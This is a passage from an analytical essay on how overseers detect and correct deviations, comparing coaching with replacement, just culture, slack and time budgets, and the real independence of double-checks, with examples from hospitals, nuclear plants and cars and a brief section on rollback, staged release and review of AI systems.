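The overseer also soon sees when a fast correction has failed and can try something else, whereas failed coaching may stay hidden for weeks. Suppose a nurse used to bypass the pump's drug library about once every 20 days, and coaching has a 70% chance of curing the habit for good. If 20 days pass without a relapse, there's still a 14% chance that the coaching failed and the nurse just hasn't had occasion to bypass the library again, so two good weeks are too few for a manager to declare success. After 60 days the chance is 2%.

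Restrictions can preserve most of a person's usefulness. Under ICAO's reasoning, a pilot with up to about a 1% chance of incapacitation per year may still fly with a second pilot, but that limit can't be used for a pilot flying passengers alone. The restriction's effectiveness depends on the second pilot's ability to notice the incapacitation and take over.

Replacement can create new risks. ICAO's chapter suggests that grounding experienced pilots with minor health problems might make flying less safe if younger, healthier but less experienced pilots replaced them. It adds that few data exist on how experience affects accident risk.

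Replacing a machine can be one of the fastest ways to correct a problem. If a hospital's AI tool starts misreading scans after an update, the hospital may be able to restore the earlier version the same day. It also knows how the earlier version performed, which it wouldn't know about a newly retrained one. But a rollback doesn't help if the earlier version had the same fault or if the patients have changed since. It may also bring back faults that the update fixed. Withdrawing the tool ends its errors, but staff then have to read the scans without it, and they may be out of practice.

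Leaving a machine in service while its developers improve it can be riskier than coaching one person on the job, because a faulty model can make the same error in every hospital that uses it, whereas a careless nurse endangers only their own patients.

### Does coaching work?

Some of the best evidence comes from surgery, where researchers can record operations and score them. *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance* reports a randomised trial with 18 surgeons performing keyhole gallbladder removals. Nine received coaching based on an AI system and nine taught themselves. The coached surgeons' median score rose from 31 to 40 between their first and last operations. The self-taught surgeons' score rose from 34 to 38, which could have been chance. The coached group's final score was significantly higher than the self-taught group's.

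The difference was larger for a safety step in which the surgeon clearly exposes the structures around the gallbladder before cutting, which helps avoid injuring the bile duct by mistake. By the last operation, seven of the nine coached surgeons scored at least 5 on this step, compared with one of the nine others.

Many trials of coaching are small. Anderson, Gillanders and colleagues (2025), in *Video Killed the Radio Star*, found 15 randomised trials of coaching with surgical videos, with 382 participants in total, or about 25 per trial. Software may also be able to coach. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* combined three trials with 281 participants and found no significant difference in technical skill between medical students coached by software and those taught by experts. But these students had no surgical experience, and teaching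 a willing beginner is different from correcting an experienced surgeon who has drifted into a bad habit.

A programme at Vanderbilt University Medical Center counts unsolicited complaints from patients, which predict malpractice claims, and responds in stages. After a single worrying report, a colleague talks informally with the doctor. If a pattern persists, a trained colleague holds a formal meeting with the doctor. If the doctor still doesn't change, someone in authority imposes a plan, and the last stage is disciplinary action.

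According to AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, the formal meetings are for doctors whose complaint scores are high enough to be associated with malpractice claims, generally the top 3% to 8% of a medical group. The colleague shows the doctor the full complaints and how their record compares with other doctors' locally and nationally. *Unsolicited Patient Complaints Following the 21st Century Cures Act Information-Blocking Rule* puts the programme's database at more than 60,000 US doctors.

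In an interview with HealthLeaders, a trade publication, Vanderbilt's William Cooper said that the informal conversation is held in private and usually takes 90 seconds to two minutes. He said that 80% of doctors corrected themselves after a colleague spoke to them about patient complaints. In a related scheme for complaints from staff, 70% to 75% had no further complaints. An earlier count, from 2005 to 2009, was less favourable. Colleagues met with 373 high-risk doctors, of whom 64% improved their risk score by at least 15%, 19% stayed about the same and 17% got worse.

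Those figures probably overstate the effect of the conversations, because the programme selects doctors when their record is unusually bad. If every doctor averaged four complaints a year, about 5% would get eight or more in a given year by chance alone, roughly the share that Vanderbilt selects. The next year, these doctors would average four again, so their complaints would halve even if nobody spoke to them. Real doctors do differ, so chance can't explain all the complaints, but only a comparison group could show how much the conversations add.

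Few studies in this field have comparison groups. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* (Schultz, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 18 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims against doctors. Fourteen just compared the numbers before and after, and only two covered programmes run by colleagues. Schultz and colleagues rate the evidence as very weak. Still, a two-minute conversation takes so little effort that it is worth trying even if its effect is modest, as long as the doctor isn't endangering patients in the meantime.

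### Coaching or replacement: an example

In the workshop from the earlier example, an unguarded saw injures someone with a chance of about 2% a day. Suppose one worker now leaves the guard off every day. The manager could coach him at the saw for ten days, which works 70% of the time. If it fails, replacing him takes three more days. Or the manager could replace him right away, also within three days, but the newcomer has a 25% chance of leaving the guard off for ten days before somebody corrects it. (All these numbers are invented.)

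With coaching, the guard stays off for 10 days, plus 3 more in the 30% of cases where coaching fails, or 10.9 days on average. At a 2% risk of injury per day, that is about 0.22 expected injuries. The newcomer who takes over when coaching fails may also leave the guard off, which raises the figure to 0.23. With immediate replacement, the guard stays off for 3 days, plus 10 more in 25% of cases. That averages 5.5 days and 0.11 expected injuries, about half as many as with coaching.

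Coaching does badly here because the danger continues during it. Even if successful coaching took effect halfway through, after five days, it would still do worse than replacement, with 0.16 expected injuries. The table shows what happens if the manager suspends the worker from the saw immediately.

| Response | Average days with the guard off | Expected injuries at 2% a day | At 0.2% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
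| Coach him at the saw | 11.65 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| Replace him within 3 days | 5.5 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Suspend him, leave the saw idle, then replace him | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Suspend him, leave the saw idle, coach him and test him before he returns | 0.75 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| The same, but a newcomer uses the saw for the 10 days | 3.25 | 0.065 | 0.0065 |
| Suspend him, leave the saw idle and coach him, but don't test him | 4.65 | 0.093 | 0.0093 |

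Coaching is now the safest option if the saw can sit idle for ten days. If a newcomer has to run it during that time, coaching is slightly worse than suspending and replacing the operator, because the newcomer may also leave the guard off.

Skipping the test before he returns makes the expected number of injuries six times as high, assuming it takes ten days to notice that the coaching failed and three more to replace him (last row). A real test would miss some failures, so the true benefit of testing is smaller.

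There's a simple rule for coaching someone who stays on the task. Let R be the average number of dangerous days that replacement would involve, here 5.5, and let p be the chance that coaching works. If each coaching attempt that fails leads to replacement, coaching is safer only if:

days of coaching < p × R

The limit on coaching time here is 0.7 × 5.5 days, or just under four days. Even if coaching always worked, the limit would be 5.5 days.

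The rate of harm doesn't appear in this rule, so it affects how much the safer option is worth but not which option is safer. At a rate of 2% a day, replacing the worker prevents 0.12 injuries compared with coaching him at the saw. If an injury costs a million dollars, that is worth about $120,000, or about $12,000 at a rate of 0.2% a day. If replacing him costs $50,000 more than coaching him, the manager should replace him in the first case and coach him in the second.

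### Just culture and the fear of punishment

Whether to coach or replace someone also depends on why they deviated. Many airlines and hospitals have adopted "just culture", an approach that James Reason helped to popularise. It bases the response on the choice the person made rather than on how much harm followed.

A nurse who misses a decimal point gets support, and the hospital looks at the pump's keypad and the checking procedure. A nurse who skips the drug library to save time gets coaching, and the hospital asks why the library is so slow to use. A nurse who knows that a setting puts the patient in serious danger, and uses it anyway for no good reason, is reckless and faces discipline. If someone sets out to poison a patient, the hospital immediately removes their access and calls the police.

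Managers often can't tell these cases apart at first, but they don't need to before stopping the pump. ICAO's chapter makes the same point about pilots. During a flight, the rest of the crew often can't tell whether a pilot is performing badly because of a seizure, fatigue or a personal problem, and the cause doesn't matter until someone has to decide whether the pilot should fly again.

The main argument for just culture is that fear of punishment delays detection. Many errors are found only because the person who made them reports them. If people expect punishment, they will keep quiet, and their errors will last until somebody else finds them.

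Suppose a reported error lasts one day and an unreported one lasts ten. If staff report 80% of their errors, the average error lasts 2.8 days. If fear of punishment cuts reporting to 40%, the average rises to 6.4 days. If an error carries the same risk each day it lasts, punishment would have to prevent 56% of errors to make up for the longer delays. That seems unlikely for slips, since they aren't deliberate.

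Amy Edmondson found indirect evidence of such silence in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of eight hospital nursing units. She expected better-led teams to make fewer drug errors, but they had higher rates of detected errors. Interviews suggested that nurses in those teams were more willing to talk about mistakes, while nurses elsewhere feared blame and hid them. With so few units, the result is suggestive at best.

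In 2001 Denmark passed a law that let aviation staff report incidents confidentially and without punishment. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) by the Global Aviation Information Network. However, the same law made it an offence not to report, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from leniency. More reports also don't necessarily mean fewer accidents.

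ICAO's chapter argues, without giving data, that pilots may hide medical problems from examiners if they see the medical standards as unjust. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* describes a survey of about 120 doctors on a type of hospital review that anonymous reports can trigger. About 71% said these reviews led to delays or defensive medicine, and 57% avoided complex cases. The survey didn't measure whether doctors hid errors, and doctors with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Some comments also suggest that easy, safe reporting can be misused. One doctor wrote that the head of the department used the process to target enemies.

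Punishment does work in some settings. *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (Wilson et al., 2010) reviewed 35 studies. Those that measured fatal and serious crashes near the cameras found reductions of 11% to 44%, though most of the studies were not very rigorous. Speeding is usually a choice, so drivers can respond to the threat of a fine. Cameras also detect speeding without relying on drivers to report themselves, so punishment can't reduce detection by discouraging reports.

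The case against punishing errors is therefore strongest where the overseer depends on people to report their own errors. A hospital that automatically checks every pump's log would lose less information by punishing nurses who bypass the drug library than one that relies on self-reports. But the log doesn't record why a nurse bypassed the library, and nurses who fear punishment are less likely to explain.

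## How much time does slack buy?

Slack, such as a slower pump, a larger tank or an empty hospital bed, gives an overseer more time to prevent harm, even if they can't notice or correct deviations any faster. It helps most when harm builds up steadily and the overseer's response time is predictable, and much less when the deviation grows exponentially or managers have already used the slack for something else.

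### A slower pump and a smaller bag

In the earlier pump example, a nurse set 50 millilitres an hour instead of 5, and the patient could tolerate this for about an hour. Suppose the harm depends on the total amount infused and begins at 50 millilitres. If the pump refuses any rate above 25 millilitres an hour, the worst error that can still get through takes two hours to do harm. The real gain is probably larger, since the patient's body clears some of the drug during the extra hour.

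In that example, colleagues took an average of 30 minutes to notice the error and another 20 to correct it, and about 26% of such patients came to harm. With two hours available instead of one, the share falls to 3.6% (exp(−100 ÷ 30)). Halving the mean detection delay reduced it only to 7%. Doubling the available time does more because correction still takes 20 minutes, so the time left for detection rises from 40 minutes to 100.

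The FDA suggests that pharmacists help set dose limits in pumps' drug libraries, including "hard" limits, which staff can't override. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, a study in a neonatal intensive care unit, found that 21 of 601 reported medication errors involved a wrong infusion rate. From these reports, it derived rates of two, five and ten times the intended one to test the unit's limits.

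A smaller bag limits the total infused, not the rate. A 40-millilitre bag running at 50 millilitres an hour is empty after 48 minutes, before the patient has received a harmful amount, and the pump sounds an alarm. In a hospital studied in *The effect of an IoT-based intelligent infusion monitoring system*, nurses responded to end-of-infusion alarms in 2.5 minutes on average. The bag should have lasted eight hours, so the nurse has good reason to suspect the rate, although a hurried nurse might just hang another bag.

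The bag in the Canadian chemotherapy case held a four-day supply of fluorouracil, 5,250 milligrams, according to Dobish, Greenall and Hyland in *Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident*. If the pharmacy had supplied four one-day bags, the first would have run out after an hour, and the patient would have received only one day's dose. The clinic later achieved the same limit by rechecking the pump after an hour, but that relies on a nurse spotting the wrong number. Somebody would have had to change the smaller bags every day, though, and the patient was staying outside the hospital.

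Another option is a device with a fixed rate that staff can't change. BC Cancer's *Pharmacy FAQ Infusor Rate Error Checklist* lists infusors with rates between 1.5 and 10 millilitres an hour. Even the fastest would have taken over 11 hours to empty the Canadian patient's bag, instead of four. Staff can still pick the wrong infusor. Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Possible Good Use of a Checklist* (2015) describes a patient who received seven days' worth of fluorouracil in two days because it ran at 5 millilitres an hour instead of 1.5.

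Smaller bags also run out more often, which adds to an already high number of alarms. The 99 monitoring devices in the hospital study produced 114,793 in a year. When a drug wears off within minutes, an empty bag is itself dangerous, and Waterson and Bedner stress in *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times* (2019) that infusions of such drugs have to continue without a break. So although a smaller bag gives staff more time to catch an overdose, it leaves them less time to prevent an interruption.

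### Time budgets

Engineers check whether there is enough time by adding up everything that has to happen before the deadline:

time to raise the alarm + time to recognise and diagnose + time to act + time for the system to respond + margin ≤ time available

Industries differ mainly in how they set the margin and in how much they rely on people.

Operators in the process industry should have at least 20 to 30 minutes to answer an alarm. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the British regulator HSE, treats such an alarm and its operator together as reducing risk by a factor of up to ten. A company that claims a larger reduction has to meet the standard for safety instrumented systems, which normally shut a plant down automatically.

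For automatic shutdowns, a common rule of thumb is that the response should take less than half the time available (the process safety time). Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls this somewhat arbitrary. In his view, the margin is there because equipment slows down with age, for example when deposits make a valve stick. If the response time grows by a fraction G each year, then after M years:

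response time = response time when new × exp(G × M)

A response that takes half the process safety time can slow down by 7% a year for ten years before it exceeds that time. Dearden suggests allowing for 2% a year for valves in clean service. At that rate, with 60 seconds available, a shutdown could take 49 seconds when new and still be fast enough ten years later, while the half-time rule of thumb would limit it to 30 seconds. He offers his percentages "for want of anything better" and wants plants to measure the response time at each test.

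Nuclear regulators allow people more time to respond. In its guidance *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a plant to stay safe for about 30 minutes without any operator action. Faults that need a faster response should trigger the safety systems automatically. The table shows how ONR divides up the time, with invented figures for one fault.

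| Point | What happens | Minute |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The plant needs a safety system to act | 0 |
| T1 | The control room gets a signal | 1 |
| Tp | The operators have diagnosed the fault and are ready to act | 19 |
| T2 | The safety analysis may start to count on their actions | 31 |
| Tc | They finish the action | 41 |
| T3 | Last moment at which the safety system can start in time | 50 |
| T4 | The plant is safe | 70 |

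A plan works if Tc comes before T3. This one has 12 minutes of margin between Tp and T2 and another 9 between Tc and T3. If diagnosis took until minute 45, the action would end at minute 55 and the plan would fail. ONR counts the 30 minutes from the signal, while a group of Western European regulators counts them from the start of the fault. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

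ONR admits that the 30 minutes did not come from an analysis of how long operators need. The reasoning is that people make the most errors just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered a similar rule in 1982, its staff assumed in *Item B-17* that trained operators fail once in 100 times in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 times later, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000. On those figures, operators who wait are a tenth as likely to fail, but the staff chose the figures to rank the issue, and the NRC called the analysis subjective and very uncertain. It closed the issue in 2000 without any new requirement.

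Operators' early errors can include switching off protection that is working. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically, but within minutes the operators reduced the flow because an instrument seemed to show too much water. Much of the reactor core then melted. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects designs to let operators start a safety system early but not disable one that is responding correctly.

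The 30 minutes don't apply everywhere. ONR accepts that a crane driver may be able to react much faster, because the driver is already watching the load and the right response is always to stop.

Cars have far less time. The standard ISO 26262 defines the "fault-tolerant time interval" as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. *FTTI* (2024), an engineering blog post, gives 500 milliseconds as an example for unintended acceleration. That is less than the fastest average takeover in the driving studies (0.69 seconds), so an automatic safety mechanism has to respond instead of the driver.

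Detection and reaction together must fit within the interval, and the chip maker Texas Instruments notes that this determines how often the electronics have to check themselves. For example, a car might check its accelerator signal every 100 milliseconds and, to avoid false alarms, react only after three bad readings in a row. Detection then takes up to 300 milliseconds, which leaves 200 of a 500-millisecond interval to cut the engine's power. If the car checked every 200 milliseconds, detection could take 600, which is longer than the interval.

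The 500 milliseconds are an inexact figure. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), engineers can record when a fault starts but usually rely on judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) reports that the standard requires companies to divide up the interval but gives very little guidance on how.

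### A budget that fits on average

Suppose a tank overflows 30 minutes after its outlet blocks. The alarm sounds after 2 minutes, and the valves need 5 minutes to take effect, so the operator has 23 minutes to recognise the problem, diagnose it and act. A typical operator takes 10 minutes, so the whole response takes 17 of the 30 minutes, which looks comfortable.

Whether the slack is enough depends on the slow operators. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) summarises response times from simulated nuclear emergencies. The times roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which most responses are near the median but a few take far longer. One response in 20 takes longer than the 95th percentile, which was up to six times the median. Chang suggests that twice the median is reasonable for long tasks, but response times varied much more for tasks under about 20 minutes.

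If r is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, the logarithm of the response time has a standard deviation of σ = ln(r) ÷ 1.645, and:

chance of being late = 1 − Φ[ln(time left ÷ median) ÷ σ]

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a method of this type for estimating how often a crew fails to respond in time. The table applies it to the tank, which leaves the operator 23 minutes, and to a bigger tank that takes an hour to overflow, which leaves 53 minutes.

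| 95th percentile ÷ median | Mean response | Late with 23 minutes | Late with 53 minutes | Time needed to be late only once in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 minutes | 2.4% | 0.004% | 27 minutes |
| 3 | 12 minutes | 11% | 0.6% | 47 minutes |
| 6 | 18 minutes | 22% | 6% | 126 minutes |

Even in the last row, the whole sequence takes an average of 25 of the 30 minutes, including 18 for the operator's response, yet the tank overflows in more than one case in five. A bigger tank almost eliminates the risk if operators' response times are consistent, but still leaves a 6% risk if they vary widely. A plant with very uneven response times should therefore find out why some responses are so slow before it pays for a bigger tank.

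*Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) warns that a single figure for response time can hide the risk from differences between crews. Chang points out that the data include crews who made mistakes, such as starting with the wrong procedure, which lengthens the tail of the response-time distribution, but real operators make such mistakes too. There is little data on work outside control rooms, and the time available is uncertain, partly because operators' actions can change it.

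Automation can deal with the tail by taking over just before it is too late. *Grace time* sets that moment at the predicted time of the accident minus the time the automatic system needs. For the 30-minute tank, with an automatic valve that also needs 5 minutes, this is minute 25. A slow operator then causes an unnecessary shutdown instead of a spill, as long as the automatic system works.

### Tight coupling and hospitals that "go solid"

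So far, we have assumed that each deviation has its own slack. In a large organisation, one delay can also use up the time available to correct other deviations.

The sociologist Charles Perrow made slack central to *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he began after the Three Mile Island accident. He called a system "tightly coupled" if its steps must follow one another promptly and in a fixed order, with little spare stock, equipment or staff. A chemical plant is tightly coupled because a reaction continues while someone repairs a pump, whereas a university is loosely coupled because a cancelled lecture can take place next week. Perrow argued that when a system's parts also interact in complicated ways, failures will combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling leaves no time to work out what is happening. He concluded that some accidents in such systems are inevitable.

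Hospitals can move from one condition to the other within a day. Richard Cook, a doctor and safety researcher, and Jens Rasmussen described this in *"Going Solid"* (2005), using a phrase from nuclear engineering. Many reactors have a vessel that holds steam above water. The steam compresses easily, so pressure changes slowly. If water fills the vessel, a little more water makes the pressure jump, and the plant has "gone solid". The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling because they feared this.

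Empty beds give a hospital slack. When intensive care has a free bed, a patient can go there straight from surgery. When it is full, the patient stays in the recovery room, which then has no space for the next patient, so the next operation has to wait. An hour's delay in discharging one patient then delays surgery immediately. Staff also spend their time looking for beds, which leaves them less time to notice that a patient is getting worse.

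The cushion disappears well before average occupancy reaches 100%. Take an intensive care unit with ten beds where patients arrive at random and stay four days on average, with stays varying exponentially. Erlang's formula for queues gives these results:

| Average occupancy | Patients who find every bed taken | Average wait over all patients |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 22% | 7 hours |
| 85% | 53% | 34 hours |
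| 95% | 83% | 6.6 days |

Real hospitals would postpone operations or send patients elsewhere long before the wait reached six days. But the wait rises from 7 hours to 34 when only one and a half more beds are occupied on average.

Some organisations deliberately keep spare people and skills. In the 1980s, Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which did dangerous work with few accidents, and called them "high-reliability organisations". *It’s time to step it up* lists overlapping competence, tasks and responsibility among the explanations for their success, along with testing and training. For example, when one air traffic controller's sector gets busy, colleagues gather round to help watch the screen. This gives the controller extra time to think, but it is possible only when some colleagues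 are free and know more than their own job.

This evidence is limited because the researchers chose organisations with good records and then looked for what they had in common. These organisations also trained constantly and had strong support for safety, so nobody can tell how much of their record is due to the spare people. The queueing argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on which organisations researchers chose.

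### When slack disappears or doesn't help

Slack costs money. At 70% occupancy, the ten-bed unit pays for three empty beds on an average day. At 85%, it treats 21% more patients in the same beds, and the benefit to those patients is easier to see than a crisis that empty beds prevented. Managers under production pressure therefore tend to fill spare beds and assign spare staff, and a safety plan written when the slack existed may still depend on it.

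Slack can also hide a deviation. Suppose a machine starts making faulty parts, and the next machine rejects them as soon as they reach it. With an hour's stock between the two machines, staff discover the fault after an hour. With five days' stock, they discover it after five days and have five days of faulty parts to throw away. Toyota kept its stocks low partly for this reason.

Slack can still be worthwhile when it delays detection. In the pump example, the blood-pressure alarm sounded after 20 minutes, with 40 left. At half the rate, it might sound after 40 minutes, with 80 left. The factory gets no such benefit because its losses grow until someone notices. Overseers can often avoid the delay by measuring how quickly the slack is running out. A nurse can do this with a strip on the bag that marks where the fluid level should be each hour. This is one of the secondary checks the FDA recommends.

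Extra capacity adds little time when a deviation grows exponentially. In the earlier example, the deviation grew at a rate of 0.1 a day and became harmful after about 23 days, at ten times its starting size. Doubling the size the system could tolerate would extend that to only 30 days, whereas it would double the time if the deviation grew by a constant amount each day. A hospital that doubles its beds during an epidemic gains only one doubling time, perhaps a week. Halving the growth rate would double the time available, so slowing the spread usually helps more than adding beds.

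Even ample time doesn't make an overseer reliable. ONR warns that available time is never the only influence on operators' performance and may not be the main one. For example, a crew with two hours to respond can spend all of it on the wrong problem if a display is misleading.

### Slack for AI systems

Developers and users of AI systems can create slack by making actions reversible. If an agent moves deleted files to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, the user has 30 days to notice a wrong deletion. An email has no such period unless the system delays sending it. In a consensus report on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) point out that publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, spreads its risks irreversibly. The developer can't withdraw the model after publication, however soon somebody finds a fault.

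Staged release, in which a developer first offers a new model to a small share of users, slows the harm. Bengio and colleagues recommend cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials, to study effects on users' mental health. In an invented example, a fully released model serves a million people a day and harms one in 10,000, the developer recognises the fault after 20 cases, and withdrawing the model takes a day. With a full release, the 20 cases occur within five hours, and another 100 people are harmed before the model is withdrawn. With a release to 1% of users, recognition takes 20 days, but only one more person is harmed. Both releases harm 20 people before detection, so nearly all the benefit comes during the correction delay.

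In batch review, an agent's proposed actions wait until a person reviews them, perhaps once a day. The reviewer can then see how the actions fit together, which is hard when they appear one prompt at a time. But this also delays useful actions, and a reviewer with 200 actions to approve by the end of the day will probably skim.

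## How much does a second check catch?

If two checks each miss 10% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Real pairs of checks usually miss more, because whatever misled the first checker often misleads the second, and people tend to check less carefully when they know someone else is checking.

### Why two miss rates aren't enough

The chance that an error gets past both checks is:

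chance that the first check misses it × chance that the second misses it, given that the first did

The share of errors that both checks miss equals the product of their individual miss rates only if the second check catches errors the first one missed as often as it catches errors in general. Statisticians call such checks independent.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses this multiplication to defend imperfect AI systems as safety checks. Other researchers had tested how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards and judged them unsafe for laboratory use because none scored above 70%. Radpour replies that an AI system can be useful alongside a person even if nobody should rely on it alone. Radpour calculates that if a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 40%, together they will miss only 8%.

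But suppose the AI misses 70% of the hazards the researcher missed. Then both miss 14% of all hazards, and adding the AI reduces the miss rate by 6 percentage points instead of 12. The AI's overall miss rate is still 40% if it misses 32.5% of the hazards the researcher caught. With individual miss rates of 20% and 40%, the joint miss rate could be anything from zero to 20%, depending on how much the misses overlap.

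Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, but argues that an AI adviser mostly makes different errors from a person, since software doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision. This is a good reason to expect an AI to catch lapses of attention, but a weaker reason to expect it to catch hazards that few people know about, because language models learn largely from what people have written.

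Radpour doesn't measure the overlap. A laboratory could measure it by planting hazards and counting how many of those the researcher missed also got past the AI. It would need to plant many, because the researcher would miss about 40 out of 200, and only those 40 show how good the AI is as a second check.

### Shared causes and hard cases

Engineers often describe dependence with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming developed for nuclear reactors in the 1970s. It splits each component's failures into two groups. A share β (beta) have a common cause that disables every copy at once, and the rest strike each copy separately. If each copy fails with probability q:

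chance that both fail ≈ β × q + [(1 − β) × q]²

For two checks that each miss 10%, with a β of 10%, this gives a combined miss rate of 1% + 0.81%, or about 1.8%. A third check of the same kind reduces it only to about 1.1%, and adding more checks cannot bring it below 1%.

Common causes matter more when each component is reliable, as the table shows.

| Each one fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if β is 10% | How many times worse |
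|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 101 |

For hardware, engineers commonly assume a β between 1% and 10%, based on records of similar equipment or on a checklist of how well the design separates the copies. The model is easy to use, but engineers can't tell from a single number what the common cause is or how to remove it.

Even a maintenance schedule can create dependence. The tank's cut-off switch in the earlier example was out of action about 5% of the time with yearly tests. Two such switches would both be out of action 0.25% of the time if they were independent. But if staff test both on the same day, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test, which raises the figure to about 0.33%. Testing them six months apart reduces it to 0.21% at no extra cost.

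Dependence can also arise without any shared event, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose that 90% of errors are easy and each checker misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each checker misses 82%. Each checker then misses 10% overall. Two checkers who never communicate will both miss 6.8% of errors, nearly all of them hard, instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

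Eckhardt and Lee worked out the general rule for computer programs in 1985:

chance that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate from one error to another

The variance is zero only if every error is equally hard to spot. Otherwise, two equally skilled checkers together miss more errors than the simple multiplication predicts, even if neither has seen the other's answer.

### Two signatures or two checks

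When a nurse double-checks a pump independently, she starts from the doctor's order, works out the rate herself and only then looks at the display. In practice, her colleague may say "Five millilitres an hour, all right?" and wait for her to agree. Researchers call this a primed check, and it leaves the same two signatures on the chart as an independent check.

A primed checker already has an answer in mind and may look for reasons to accept it. In the Canadian chemotherapy case, a second nurse confirmed a rate of 28.8 millilitres an hour when the patient was supposed to receive 28.8 millilitres a day. Anyone who had already seen the number 28.8 could easily mistake the daily rate for confirmation of the hourly one.

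Hospitals have relied on double-checks for decades with little evidence that they work. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) found 13 studies that measured either the effect of double-checking on errors or how often nurses did it. They rated only three as good quality. In one of these, based on 1,058 observed doses in a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double-check. But nurses had not been assigned at random to check or not, so other differences could explain the lower odds. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors, and they found no study that measured harm to patients.

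The largest randomised trial in the review covered 129,234 doses on three geriatric wards in Australia. There were 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checks and 2.98 with single checks, a reduction of 29%. The trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* notes that the trial's researchers questioned whether such a small difference mattered clinically.

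In a smaller randomised trial, researchers used a simulated patient and planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug, so they knew which errors the nurses faced. They assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to give either insulin, which required a double-check, or the sedative midazolam, which didn't.

| Planted error | Caught with a single check | Caught with a double-check | Expected from two independent single checks |
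|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% | 17% |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% | 79% |

The double-checks did better than two independent single checks should have (last column), but they still missed two-thirds of the wrong doses. They may have done better because nurses are more careful with insulin whatever the policy, as Koyama and colleagues suggest. With so few pairs, the difference for the wrong dose could also be due to chance.

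Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, provide the best evidence on ordinary practice. Observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses, and noted how they carried out each check. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records to find errors, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

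The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these and an independent check for 1.0%, or 36 doses. For the other 6.5%, the check was incomplete or missing. Double-checking made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with double-checking, but the data fit anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase.

This is evidence only against primed checks, because 36 doses are far too few to judge independent ones. For another 1,577 doses, double-checking was optional, and nurses did it about a quarter of the time. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they double-checked. Nurses may check more carefully when they decide for themselves that a dose needs it, or those who ask for a second check may already be more careful.

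Other observational studies have the same problem. Machado, Henrique and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found missed doses in 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions (4.2%) and in 27 of 192 others (14.1%). They describe this as a 30% reduction, but it is a 70% reduction. The double check may not have caused the difference, because a nurse who has time to double-check a prescription and stamp it probably also has time to give every dose.

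*Medical error in neonatal units* reports an Italian survey of 89 newborn units. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that checked everything. Units that checked nothing did not have clearly higher odds than units that checked everything, which suggests that double-checking doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps some units introduced the checks because they already had many errors.

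Even when a hospital requires an independent check, nurses may skip or rush it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, found that they do so because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms or a lack of available colleagues. Some also consider the check unnecessary for low-risk drugs. Reminders, training and barcode systems seemed to help, but the evaluations were limited. Studies also often counted a check as done if somebody had documented it, so a hospital could report full compliance even if none of its checks were independent.

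In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues, 2025), 86 pairs of hospital staff in Lausanne prepared morphine for a mannequin in a room with planted errors. They detected 55% to 63% of each type of error, such as a wristband with the wrong name or a recorded opioid allergy. The typical pair performed one of the seven elements of a proper double-check.

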